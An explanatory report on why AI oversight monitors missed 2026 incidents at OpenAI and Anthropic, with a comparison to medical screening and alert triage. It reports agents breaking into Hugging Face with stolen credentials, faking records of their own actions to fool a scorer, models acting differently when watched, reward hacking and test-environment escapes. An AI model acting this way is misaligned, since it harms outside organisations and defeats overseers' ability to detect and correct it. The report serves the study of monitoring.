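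Monitoring failed in a different way over the next eleven days. The monitors that read models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, so OpenAI's coverage of almost all its coding traffic was little help with agents in a research test. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that Hugging Face's own security team and agents had detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

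The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, so it did not concern Hugging Face either. Staff linked the agents to Hugging Face only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the report as saying that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Missing a warning is a different failure from not acting on one. A better monitor could have supplied a warning that was missing in mid-July, but people already had the information in May and June.

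Nearly everything known about the three early warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent a total of six days at the company trying to understand how the models had behaved. OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), and all three warnings came before then.

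### Would the new monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, the page would have been the fourth warning and would have left the least time to act. People at OpenAI had already been warned three times, roughly six weeks, two weeks and six days before the break-in began on 11 July.

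The claim also covers only whether staff would have been paged. On 27 June an alert did reach on-call staff, who investigated and let the test continue. Whether a page on 9 or 10 July would have prevented the break-in depends on what the person who answered it would have done. OpenAI has since written rules for when staff must pause a run, and those may matter more than the extra warning.

Tests of this kind favour the monitor even on detection alone. OpenAI says it used the findings of its investigation to make its monitor more sensitive to the types of behaviour in the incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident checks for behaviour it has already been adjusted to catch. It may do worse on a different incident, which could involve behaviour that nobody thought to adjust it for.

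The number of false alarms is missing too. A monitor that paged staff about every run would also have given more than a day's notice. Suppose a company does 100,000 test runs a week and its monitor pages staff for 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 100 false pages a week, many of them at night, and the page about the real attack would arrive among them. Whether the new monitor would have helped depends on how many false pages it would have sent, as well as on its sensitivity.

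Anthropic ran similar tests on its own incidents and reported some failures. The offline monitor accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked only two of the three main incidents. Reporting these misses makes the results more believable, but these tests, too, used only cases the company already knew were bad. More convincing evidence would come from a monitor whose settings were fixed before an incident came to light, along with a count of how often it paged someone in ordinary weeks.

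### Anthropic's late discoveries

In the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, the problem was that nobody was looking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three to April. The company did not begin its search until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found all three by the next day.

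The models had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so the incidents were not missed among a large number of flags. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the test logs and a more thorough review of the transcripts would each have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Responsibility was also unclear. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the models connected to the internet. Neither company knew this, although either could have found it in the transcripts or network logs. When two companies can both check something, each may assume the other has.

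In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library, which automatically removed it after about an hour. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks, and Anthropic learned of the incidents only from its own search.

Volume did affect that search, which missed the transcripts of the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents to go through the runs because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The problem came from having too much material, not from alert fatigue. The missed transcripts had raised no flags, and more patient reviewers would not have found them unless someone had included them in the search.

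Hurry also affected how Anthropic judged the three incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had constrained the first analysis. This is good evidence that people judge a case less well when they are short of time. But the company had set the deadline itself, and we don't know that other flags added to the pressure.

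A later case was much less serious but still took months to become public. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The spam filter kept detectives from following a false lead, but it probably also meant that nobody there asked who had sent it.

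*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, calling the delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. A better monitor could shorten the time to detection, but not the time between discovering the tip and telling the police.

A monitor might not have flagged the tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with these instructions might have found no clear violation. Sampling could also have missed the run. If the run was in the traffic that Anthropic only sampled, each action had a 0.2% chance of being checked.

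A search can also miss a case because it was designed to find something else. In August, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests to find models that had escaped a closed environment or found a gap in it. The model that sent the tip had been working on live websites as part of its task, so it was not in a closed environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the tip and other cases, including ones where models worked around restrictions to reach data. Some involved US government websites. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. But it switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which suggests that it sees detection as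 the main weakness.

### Which failures look like overload?

The two job deletions by Claude Mythos Preview come closest to being missed because of volume. The monitor flagged them, but the second stage of the pipeline held the flags back. If Anthropic's explanation is right, software misjudged the deletions' severity. But the company needs the second stage because people cannot read every flag. With more reviewers, it could have let more of the less alarming flags through.

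The table below gives the most likely main cause of each failure. "Ownership" covers who must be told about a problem and who may stop the work.

| Case | Main cause | Part played by volume | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Ownership | None known | A duty to report the sighting to someone able to stop the runs |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Judgement of severity | Unknown | A clear rule for when to stop a test |
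| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Ownership | None known | Giving decision-makers the earlier findings before tests resumed |
| OpenAI, 8–18 July | Coverage | None known | Monitoring of research runs |
| Anthropic, attacks on real systems | Coverage and ownership | None known | Monitoring of tests, and agreement on who checks the internet connection |
| Anthropic, transcripts missed in the first search | Coverage | Indirect | A wider search |
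| Anthropic, false police tip | Probably coverage | Unknown | Wider monitoring and clearer instructions |
| Anthropic, job deletions | Judgement of severity | Indirect | A filter that passes on more flags, and people to read them |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, if OpenAI's on-call staff thought they had no authority to stop a test, the failure of 27 June was one of ownership. OpenAI's planned changes suggest it sees problems of both kinds. The company intends to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response and who can decide to pause work. It says agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may take specialists from several teams.

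OpenAI also wants "higher-fidelity signals", which should mean fewer false alarms for each real one. But OpenAI does not say that false alarms delayed anyone in May, June or July.

To tell whether overload explains the incomplete investigation, we would need to know how many other alerts the on-call staff received around 27 June, how long they spent on each, and how often similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Overload would be an unlikely explanation if they had three alerts that day, but a more plausible one if they had 300. Companies rarely publish such figures when they describe an incident. The figure of about 46 alerts a week from OpenAI's coding monitor doesn't help here, because the 27 June alert came from a separate security tool.

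Published incidents are also a poor sample for detecting overload, because they became public only after someone noticed the harm or searched the records. If a reviewer wrongly closes a real flag and no visible damage follows, the company may never learn of the mistake. Failures of coverage can also stay hidden, but a company may discover them later if it widens its monitoring. It will discover a wrongly closed flag only if someone rechecks closed cases.

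The documented failures give little support to the idea that companies miss serious cases because their monitors are too sensitive. In several of them, the monitors covered too little. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and the gap in July is a good reason to do so. But wider monitoring will send more alerts to the people on call, including more from tests in which alarming behaviour is normal. Unless staff know which findings require them to stop a run, and have the authority to stop it, they may let those tests continue too, as they did on 27 June.

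## How far does the medical comparison hold for AI oversight?

Medical evidence can help fill the gaps in what AI companies have published, but only where judging a flag resembles judging a test result.

| In medicine | For AI oversight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disease is rare among the people tested | Holds | Nearly all transcripts are harmless |
| Many findings are ambiguous | Holds | The same action can be a clever shortcut or cheating |
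| Experts have too little time | Holds | Few people can judge a difficult transcript |
| Doctors fear blame for ignoring a finding | Holds in part | Reviewers may too, but stopping work costs their employer money |
| Follow-up can injure the patient | Mostly fails | Reading a transcript injures nobody, though retraining can have side effects |
| Nobody can replay an illness | Fails | Staff can search old transcripts and rerun the model |
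| One patient's tumour is separate from the next patient's | Fails | Copies of a model share its faults |
| A tumour does not react to a scan | Fails | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| A missed tumour harms one patient | Fails | A missed case could harm a great many people |

### Ambiguity, expert time and blame

An ECG can look odd without pointing to any disease, and an agent's transcript can be just as hard to interpret. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI explains that it sometimes wants an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. This makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts count as cheating. A reviewer who sees an agent copy an answer from an old version of a file has the same difficulty deciding whether the agent cheated.

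Expert time is short in both fields. Jarmak assumes that large software organisations lacked reviewers even before agents began to write code. Anthropic had a similar shortage in spring 2026. It trains its models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and some tasks have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the work, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Automated monitors flag suspect tasks, and a person has to judge each flag. According to Anthropic, new tasks arrived faster than its systems could vet them, and flaws piled up faster than staff could fix them or filter them out.

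The company also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Doctors make much the same mistake when they override a real warning. But Anthropic does not say how many correct flags reviewers dismissed, or whether they were short of time.

The comparison probably holds only partly for fear of blame. A reviewer who dismisses a flag that turns out to be real may have to explain why, as a doctor would after ignoring an odd ECG. But a further medical test usually costs the doctor nothing and may earn the clinic money, while halting a training run costs the reviewer's employer money. Unlike most doctors, AI reviewers therefore have a reason to dismiss flags.

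### What an AI cascade costs

In the password case, a confirmed flag could lead staff to search other transcripts for borrowed passwords, ask the colleague what the agent was allowed to do, and rerun the agent to see how often it repeats the behavior. If the behavior is common, they might pause similar work, look for training tasks that rewarded it, and retrain the model.

Companies have published what some of these steps required, mostly in days rather than money. Greenblatt gives figures for the outside investigation at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company paused some of its training after the break-in.

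| Step | Example | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log search | Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems | Two days for 141,006 test runs |
| Transcript analysis | Greenblatt's investigation | Six days and about $400,000 in AI credits |
| Interviews | The same investigation | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Paused work | OpenAI, after the break-in | Two weeks of some training |
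| Paused work | Anthropic's riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
| Retraining | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, after signs of reward hacking | Three days of training discarded |

A confirmed flag from a monitor could lead to any of these steps, though not all of them began that way. The $400,000 comes to about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although some of it paid for analysing the agents' message board. The total excludes salaries and the cost of any paused work.

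The investigation grew like a medical cascade. The investigators planned two days at OpenAI but returned twice because their data was incomplete, and they substantially revised their report. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry that covers the causes in training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

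Minor findings can lead to follow-up work too. The unintended actions Anthropic reported in October had minimal real-world impact, but the company still briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

Some of this work has lasting value. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed in new ways during internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Later models can go through the same tests, whereas one patient's needless catheterisation rarely helps anyone else.

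### Searching and rerunning

Unlike doctors, staff can restart a model partway through a transcript, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with three models that had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests.

- Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when staff made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
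- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had originally stopped when it realised that its target was real. In most reruns, it kept going.

The original transcript had made the research model look safer than the other two, but Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck. A doctor cannot make such a check, because each patient's illness takes only one course.

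But reruns require access to the model. The internal model behind about 95% of the Hugging Face agents was unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers, so the outside investigators had to rely on transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Greenblatt reports that it made errors the investigators did not notice for some time, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. AI made it possible to complete the search in six days, but people still had to check its conclusions and could not check them all.

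### Copies with the same fault

AI agents are often copies of one model, so a confirmed case in one is a reason to check the others. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A reviewer who confirmed one of those nine would have had good reason to examine the other 42 next.

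Copies of a model can also misbehave for the same reason. In OpenAI's runs of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found that these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble without anyone resolving hundreds of flags one by one. In this respect, AI oversight is more like tracing a food poisoning outbreak to its source than screening for cancer.

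A mistaken dismissal can spread in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly decides that a habit is harmless and the company stops flagging it, every copy of the AI can repeat it unnoticed.

### Systems that react to monitoring

Scanning a tumour does not change how it grows, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended investigating it more deeply. Anthropic gives it as one reason a bad transcript from a test does not by itself show how a model would behave in real use.

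Models can also change what they tell people. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if staff told it no outside observer would see its answers.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and developed ways to fake the record of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Greenblatt reports that about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler fakes. The agents seem to have wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but a human reviewer would have read the same altered record.

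Using a monitor can therefore make it less sensitive, which has no real counterpart in cancer screening. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training tasks, it tried to prevent this by modifying the monitor so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

### When is a flag worth reviewing?

Reviewing a flag is worthwhile if

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the flag is correct, H is the harm that the review avoids if it is, and c is the cost of the review.

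Suppose each review takes ten minutes from an engineer who costs the company $300 an hour, so a review costs $50. If 0.1% of flags are correct, close to the lenient monitor's one in 1,100, finding one true case takes an average of 1,000 reviews, which cost $50,000. The reviews cover their cost if they prevent at least $50,000 of harm per true case.

| Share of flags that are correct | Reviews per true case | Harm avoided per true case to break even |
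|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $500 |
| 1% | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $500,000 |

For a company that trains frontier models, $50,000 is a low threshold. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used eight times that amount in AI credits alone, so avoiding one such investigation would save enough to pay for 8,000 reviews.

Each true case must threaten more harm for reviews to break even if they don't always prevent that harm. If reviewers recognise 80% of true cases and the response prevents half the damage, the break-even harm is $125,000 per true case. If a violation would never have caused harm, as in overdiagnosis, H is zero even though the flag is correct.

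False alarms can also set off cascades of follow-up work. If 5% of harmless flags each lead to $2,000 of follow-up, the average cost per flag rises from $50 to about $150, and the break-even point rises to about $150,000. Ten minutes may also be too short for a review. Each run in which Claude attacked real systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a reviewer could have read little more than a summary in ten minutes.

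### When reviewers have no time to spare

The break-even rule assumes the company can always pay $50 for one more review. If its reviewers are fully booked, reading one flag means leaving another unread.

| | Flag A | Flag B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flag is correct | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harm avoided if it is correct | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm avoided | $200 | $1,000 |
| Expected benefit after paying for the review | $150 | $950 |

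Both flags pass the break-even test, but a reviewer with time for only one should read B because it is worth more. Reading A instead costs $50 plus the $950 benefit lost by not reading B, or $1,000. If there are always enough flags like B to fill the reviewers' week, a flag with a 0.1% chance of being correct is worth reviewing only if catching a real problem would avoid at least $1 million of harm, 20 times the original figure.

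If cases take different amounts of time, the company should compare them by the expected harm avoided per hour of work. Spending half an hour on a flag to avoid $1,000 in expected harm works out to $2,000 an hour. Spending two working days on an investigation to avoid $10,000 works out to about $625 an hour, so the investigation should wait as long as there are enough of the shorter cases.

Nobody knows these figures precisely, but rough guesses are enough to rank suspected tampering with training data above a borrowed password. They won't help much in choosing between two unexplained logins.

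### Do catastrophic stakes justify any number of false alarms?

If a missed case could be catastrophic, a $50 review seems worthwhile even if it has only a tiny chance of catching that case. If the harm would be $10 billion, the review breaks even at a one in 200 million chance of preventing it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. METR agrees with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute much to a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, but that the risk is still too large to ignore. By this reasoning, even a risk that small could justify an enormous amount of review.

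This is a good argument for buying more review capacity. If reviewing the best unread flag is worth $1,000 and costs $50, the company should add reviewers until the next review is worth only what it costs. It should be willing to pay for more reviewers when the stakes are higher.

But the argument does not show that the existing reviewers would catch more bad transcripts if they were given more flags. The lenient monitor in the earlier example raises about 10,000 flags a week, nine of them correct, and the reviewers have time for 100 at ten minutes each. If the 100 highest-ranked flags include 5.7 bad transcripts on average and the reviewers recognise 80% of those, they catch about 4.6 a week. To cover all 10,000 in the same hours, they would have six seconds per flag and would need to recognise more than half of the bad transcripts to do better. Raising the harm per case from $50,000 to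 $10 billion makes each missed case more costly, but it does not let the reviewers read faster.

Higher stakes change the order of the queue when some flags point to much worse outcomes than others, but not when they apply equally to every flag. A 0.1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm is worth $10 million, while a 50% chance of preventing $10,000 is worth $5,000. So a company has good reason to review suspected sabotage before probable password violations, even if nearly all the sabotage flags are false alarms.

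Extra review may also take staff away from other work that prevents catastrophes. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month so that staff could repair them and rebuild the checks. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as reward hacking and faulty settings, and suspects that such quality control may have prevented more severe incidents.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see what effects such tasks can have. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. If the same engineers could either review flags or repair training tasks, neglecting either job could lead to a catastrophe, so which should come first depends on how much harm an extra hour of each would prevent.

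## What reduces the burden, and what does it cost in missed cases?

A company whose reviewers are fully booked can hire more of them or send them fewer flags. Hiring costs money but loses no cases. Most ways of sending fewer flags miss some real cases, and medical researchers have counted how many for a few of these methods.

### A stricter definition of a positive scan

The simplest remedy is to stop treating small abnormalities as positive. In the National Lung Screening Trial, where nearly all positive scans were false alarms, a nodule (a small spot on the lung) as small as 4 mm could make a first scan positive. In 2014 the American College of Radiology released rules called Lung-RADS. These rules raised the threshold for a first scan to an average diameter of 6 mm, according to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*. People with smaller nodules have no extra tests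 before their next yearly scan.

*Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied the new Lung-RADS rules to about 75,000 of the trial's scans.

| | Trial's rules | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, first scan | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| False-positive rate, later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity, first scan | 93.5% | 84.9% |
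| Sensitivity, later scans | 93.8% | 78.6% |

The share of cancers missed more than doubled on first scans, from 6.5% to 15.1%, and more than tripled on later ones, although *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* describes the loss of sensitivity as slight.

The margins of error that Pinsky and colleagues report imply roughly 290 cancers on first scans and 400 on later ones. On that basis, Lung-RADS would have avoided about 3,600 false alarms on first scans and missed about 25 more cancers. On later scans, it would have avoided about 8,000 false alarms and missed about 60 more cancers. In both cases, it would have missed one more cancer for every 130 to 145 false alarms avoided.

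Many of the missed cancers would have shown up on the next scan, so the loss depends on how much harm a year's delay does. 2 Minute Medicine reports no significant difference in survival between patients whose cancers Lung-RADS missed and those whose cancers it caught, but this doesn't show that a year's delay is harmless. Most of the missed cancers had counted as positive under the trial's own rules, so doctors had followed them up without waiting a year.

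Lung-RADS also prevents less harm than the drop in false alarms suggests. It removes more than half of the false alarms, but *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* cites an estimate that it would prevent about one in four of the invasive procedures that follow them. Doctors probably seldom took tissue from the smallest nodules anyway.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule, such as ignoring an agent's use of a borrowed password unless the agent also changed something outside its task. That would probably eliminate many short reviews but few long investigations. A follow-up scan protects patients with small nodules, but an ignored transcript gets no second check unless the company keeps it and runs a monitor over it later.

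### One radiologist instead of two

Sorting cases better can reduce work without missing any. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found, tested whether software could identify which mammograms need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

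Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the workload and the cancers found.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |

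Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, while recalling almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer.

Even so, the software could have caused missed cancers by sending some mammograms to only one radiologist. To check, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. For example, if a radiologist wrongly clears a woman and she is diagnosed after feeling a lump a year later, her cancer is counted as an interval cancer in her group.

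Some interval cancers are too new to have shown on any earlier scan. But random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups, so an excess in the AI group would suggest that triage had missed cases. The AI group had fewer interval cancers, at 1.55 per 1,000 women (about 82 cases) compared with 1.76 (about 93 cases) in the standard group. Chance could explain the difference, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more.

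Interval cancers also make it possible to calculate sensitivity, because they show roughly how many cancers screening missed:

AI-supported: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

Standard: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

Overdiagnosis could explain part of this improvement in sensitivity. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced before the next round (interval cancers). The other 65 might have appeared at the next screening, years later or never. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises sensitivity without helping anyone. But the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), which suggests that some of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

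Other studies find that triage saves work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two settings for software that acts as the second reader on some scans. One would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that two radiologists had found. A more cautious setting would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled the results of such studies and concluded that triage halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. But they warn that replacing the second radiologist on every scan may just move work to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements between readers. They recommend counting human readings at every stage. An AI company that cut its first-line reviews could likewise create more work for its senior investigators.

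These results support replacing two readers with one, a much smaller cut in human review than AI companies have made. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the average number of readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.15. At Anthropic, people read about one transcript for every 2,000 flags.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the interval cancer. A missed cancer usually grows until the patient notices it, but a missed transcript may cause no visible harm, or harm that nobody traces back to it. OpenAI's check of its monitor against employees' reports comes closest, though it covers only what employees notice. A company could also record every problem that later surfaces through an outage, a complaint or a security log, and find out which stage of its pipeline missed it. This would still not count misbehaviour that leaves no such trace.

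### Can software pick out the false alarms?

MASAI's software sorted scans by how likely they were to show cancer. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* describes a way to sort a monitor's alarms by how likely they are to be false. For each monitor, a model learns from unlabelled alarms and 40 known-safe transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

Those 40 transcripts looked safe to the monitor, while false alarms are safe transcripts that looked dangerous to it. A model that only learned to tell the 40 from the alarms would repeat the monitor's mistakes. To avoid this, the method shifts the safe examples towards the monitor's borderline cases, and trains the model less strongly to treat an alarm as bad if it might plausibly be false.

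The main test used 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table below compares the trained ranking with the monitors' own scores and with picking alarms at random.

| Alarms picked as most likely false | False, random order | False, monitors' scores | False, trained ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 | 12 | 23 |
| 52 | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 49 | 50 | 65 |

The monitors' own scores did no better than chance at ranking the flags. A score that separates flagged from unflagged transcripts may therefore be useless to a company that plans to read its highest-scoring flags first.

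The trained ranking did better, but 39 of the 104 flags it ranked most likely to be false were real cases. A company that discarded all 104 unread would save about 17 hours of review, at ten minutes per flag, but miss 14% of its real cases. The share of correct flags would rise only from 53% to 57%.

In a larger test, the method ranked 4,054 alarms by how likely they were to be false. Of the roughly 200 alarms in the top 5%, 94 were false and more than half were real. The paper recommends using the ranking only to decide the order of review, not to dismiss alarms. A team looking for misbehaviour would start with the alarms ranked least likely to be false.

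About half of the alarms in the main test were real, a far higher share than most companies would see. If the method discarded the same proportions of false and true flags in the earlier example, it would remove about 2,700 of the lenient monitor's 10,000 false flags each week and one or two of its nine true ones. Reviewers with time for 100 flags would still have about 7,300 to check.

### AI analysts that played down an attack

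A filter can also use a language model to read each transcript and explain what happened. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI analysts this way, and *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes one of their mistakes. An agent had used stolen credentials to try to fool Hugging Face, but the analyst that read its transcript did not clearly identify this as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was actually the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

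A second opinion helps only if the two filters tend to make different mistakes. If each filter independently misses 20% of attacks, only 4% of attacks get past both. If the filters are copies of one model with the same blind spot, nearly 20% could get past both. The investigators' analysts were agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may well have had the same weaknesses.

Greenblatt reports that different instructions improved the analysis somewhat. The investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The investigators did not catch the analysts lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any lies.

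One partial remedy is to have the filter judge an agent's actions separately from its explanations. Pramod and colleagues greatly improved one monitor by telling it to judge only what the agent did. A reviewer could likewise check the commands behind a reassuring summary, which takes longer than reading the summary but much less time than reading the whole transcript.

### Interrupting people less often

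Hospitals can keep all their drug alerts but let only the most serious ones interrupt doctors. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. Only one sorted its alerts by severity. Doctors there accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

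The 100% acceptance rate is weaker evidence of attention than it appears. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* explains that the most severe alerts were hard stops, so doctors had to accept them and could not go ahead with the order. The hospital could be this strict because these alerts made up only 0.2% of the total. A hard stop can still harm a patient who needs the blocked combination.

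Labeling an alert severe does not ensure that people follow it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, 88% of which prescribers overrode. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those, which suggests most of the overrides were reasonable.

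Half of the alerts came from one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. A more precise rule for that combination could have spared doctors thousands of interruptions. Before changing the rule, though, the hospital would need to know how many of the overrides that pharmacists questioned involved the same drugs. AI companies could look for similar reductions by grouping flags by cause and reviewing a sample from the largest group.

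The automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts also interrupts people less often. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands and 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and people saw only the blocked actions, they would see about 45 harmless actions for every dangerous one, instead of 9,999. If people miss more when targets are rare, they should make better decisions about this shorter list.

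The 11% of dangerous commands that the check misses would run without anyone seeing them. That share may be higher for less obvious dangers, since the check would also have missed one of Anthropic's three main cybersecurity incidents.

### Reading a sample of what was discarded

Filters and automated checks keep some cases from reaching people, so a company needs a way to find out what those cases are. Staff can, for example, read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag or the filter discarded.

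If staff read 300 randomly chosen discarded transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the discards are bad. If a share p is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the bad share is about 3/n when a sample of n contains no bad cases.

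The table applies the rule to the earlier example of a pipeline that discards 95,000 flags a week.

| Random discards read, all harmless | Reading time at ten minutes each | Bad share could still be | Bad cases a week could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 hours | 1% | 950 |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.1% | 95 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 0.01% | about 10 |

These limits hold only if the readers recognise every bad transcript. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 300 discards judged harmless rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

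A small random sample of discarded flags can reveal that a filter has broken, but it can't show that the filter discards almost no real cases. If a faulty update caused 5% of the discarded flags to be real cases, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. If only three of 9,500 discarded flags were real cases, a sample of 300 would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

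The Hugging Face investigators used a random sample to check whether their transcripts covered most of the activity on the agents' message board, a question well suited to sampling. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 could easily have missed an agent that wrote only a few dozen of the more than 70,000 messages and files.

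Staff can find more mistakes per hour if they review discarded transcripts that scored just below the filter's cutoff, or that two models disagree about. A clean result then applies only to those kinds of transcripts, so a company would still need some random checks to catch failures nobody expected.

### Planting known cases

Staff can plant transcripts they know are bad to learn how many real cases reach reviewers and how many of those cases the reviewers recognise. This takes far fewer transcripts than a random audit, because nobody has to wait for a rare event. If staff plant 50 bad transcripts and reviewers recognise 45, the true detection rate for such cases is probably between 78% and 97%.

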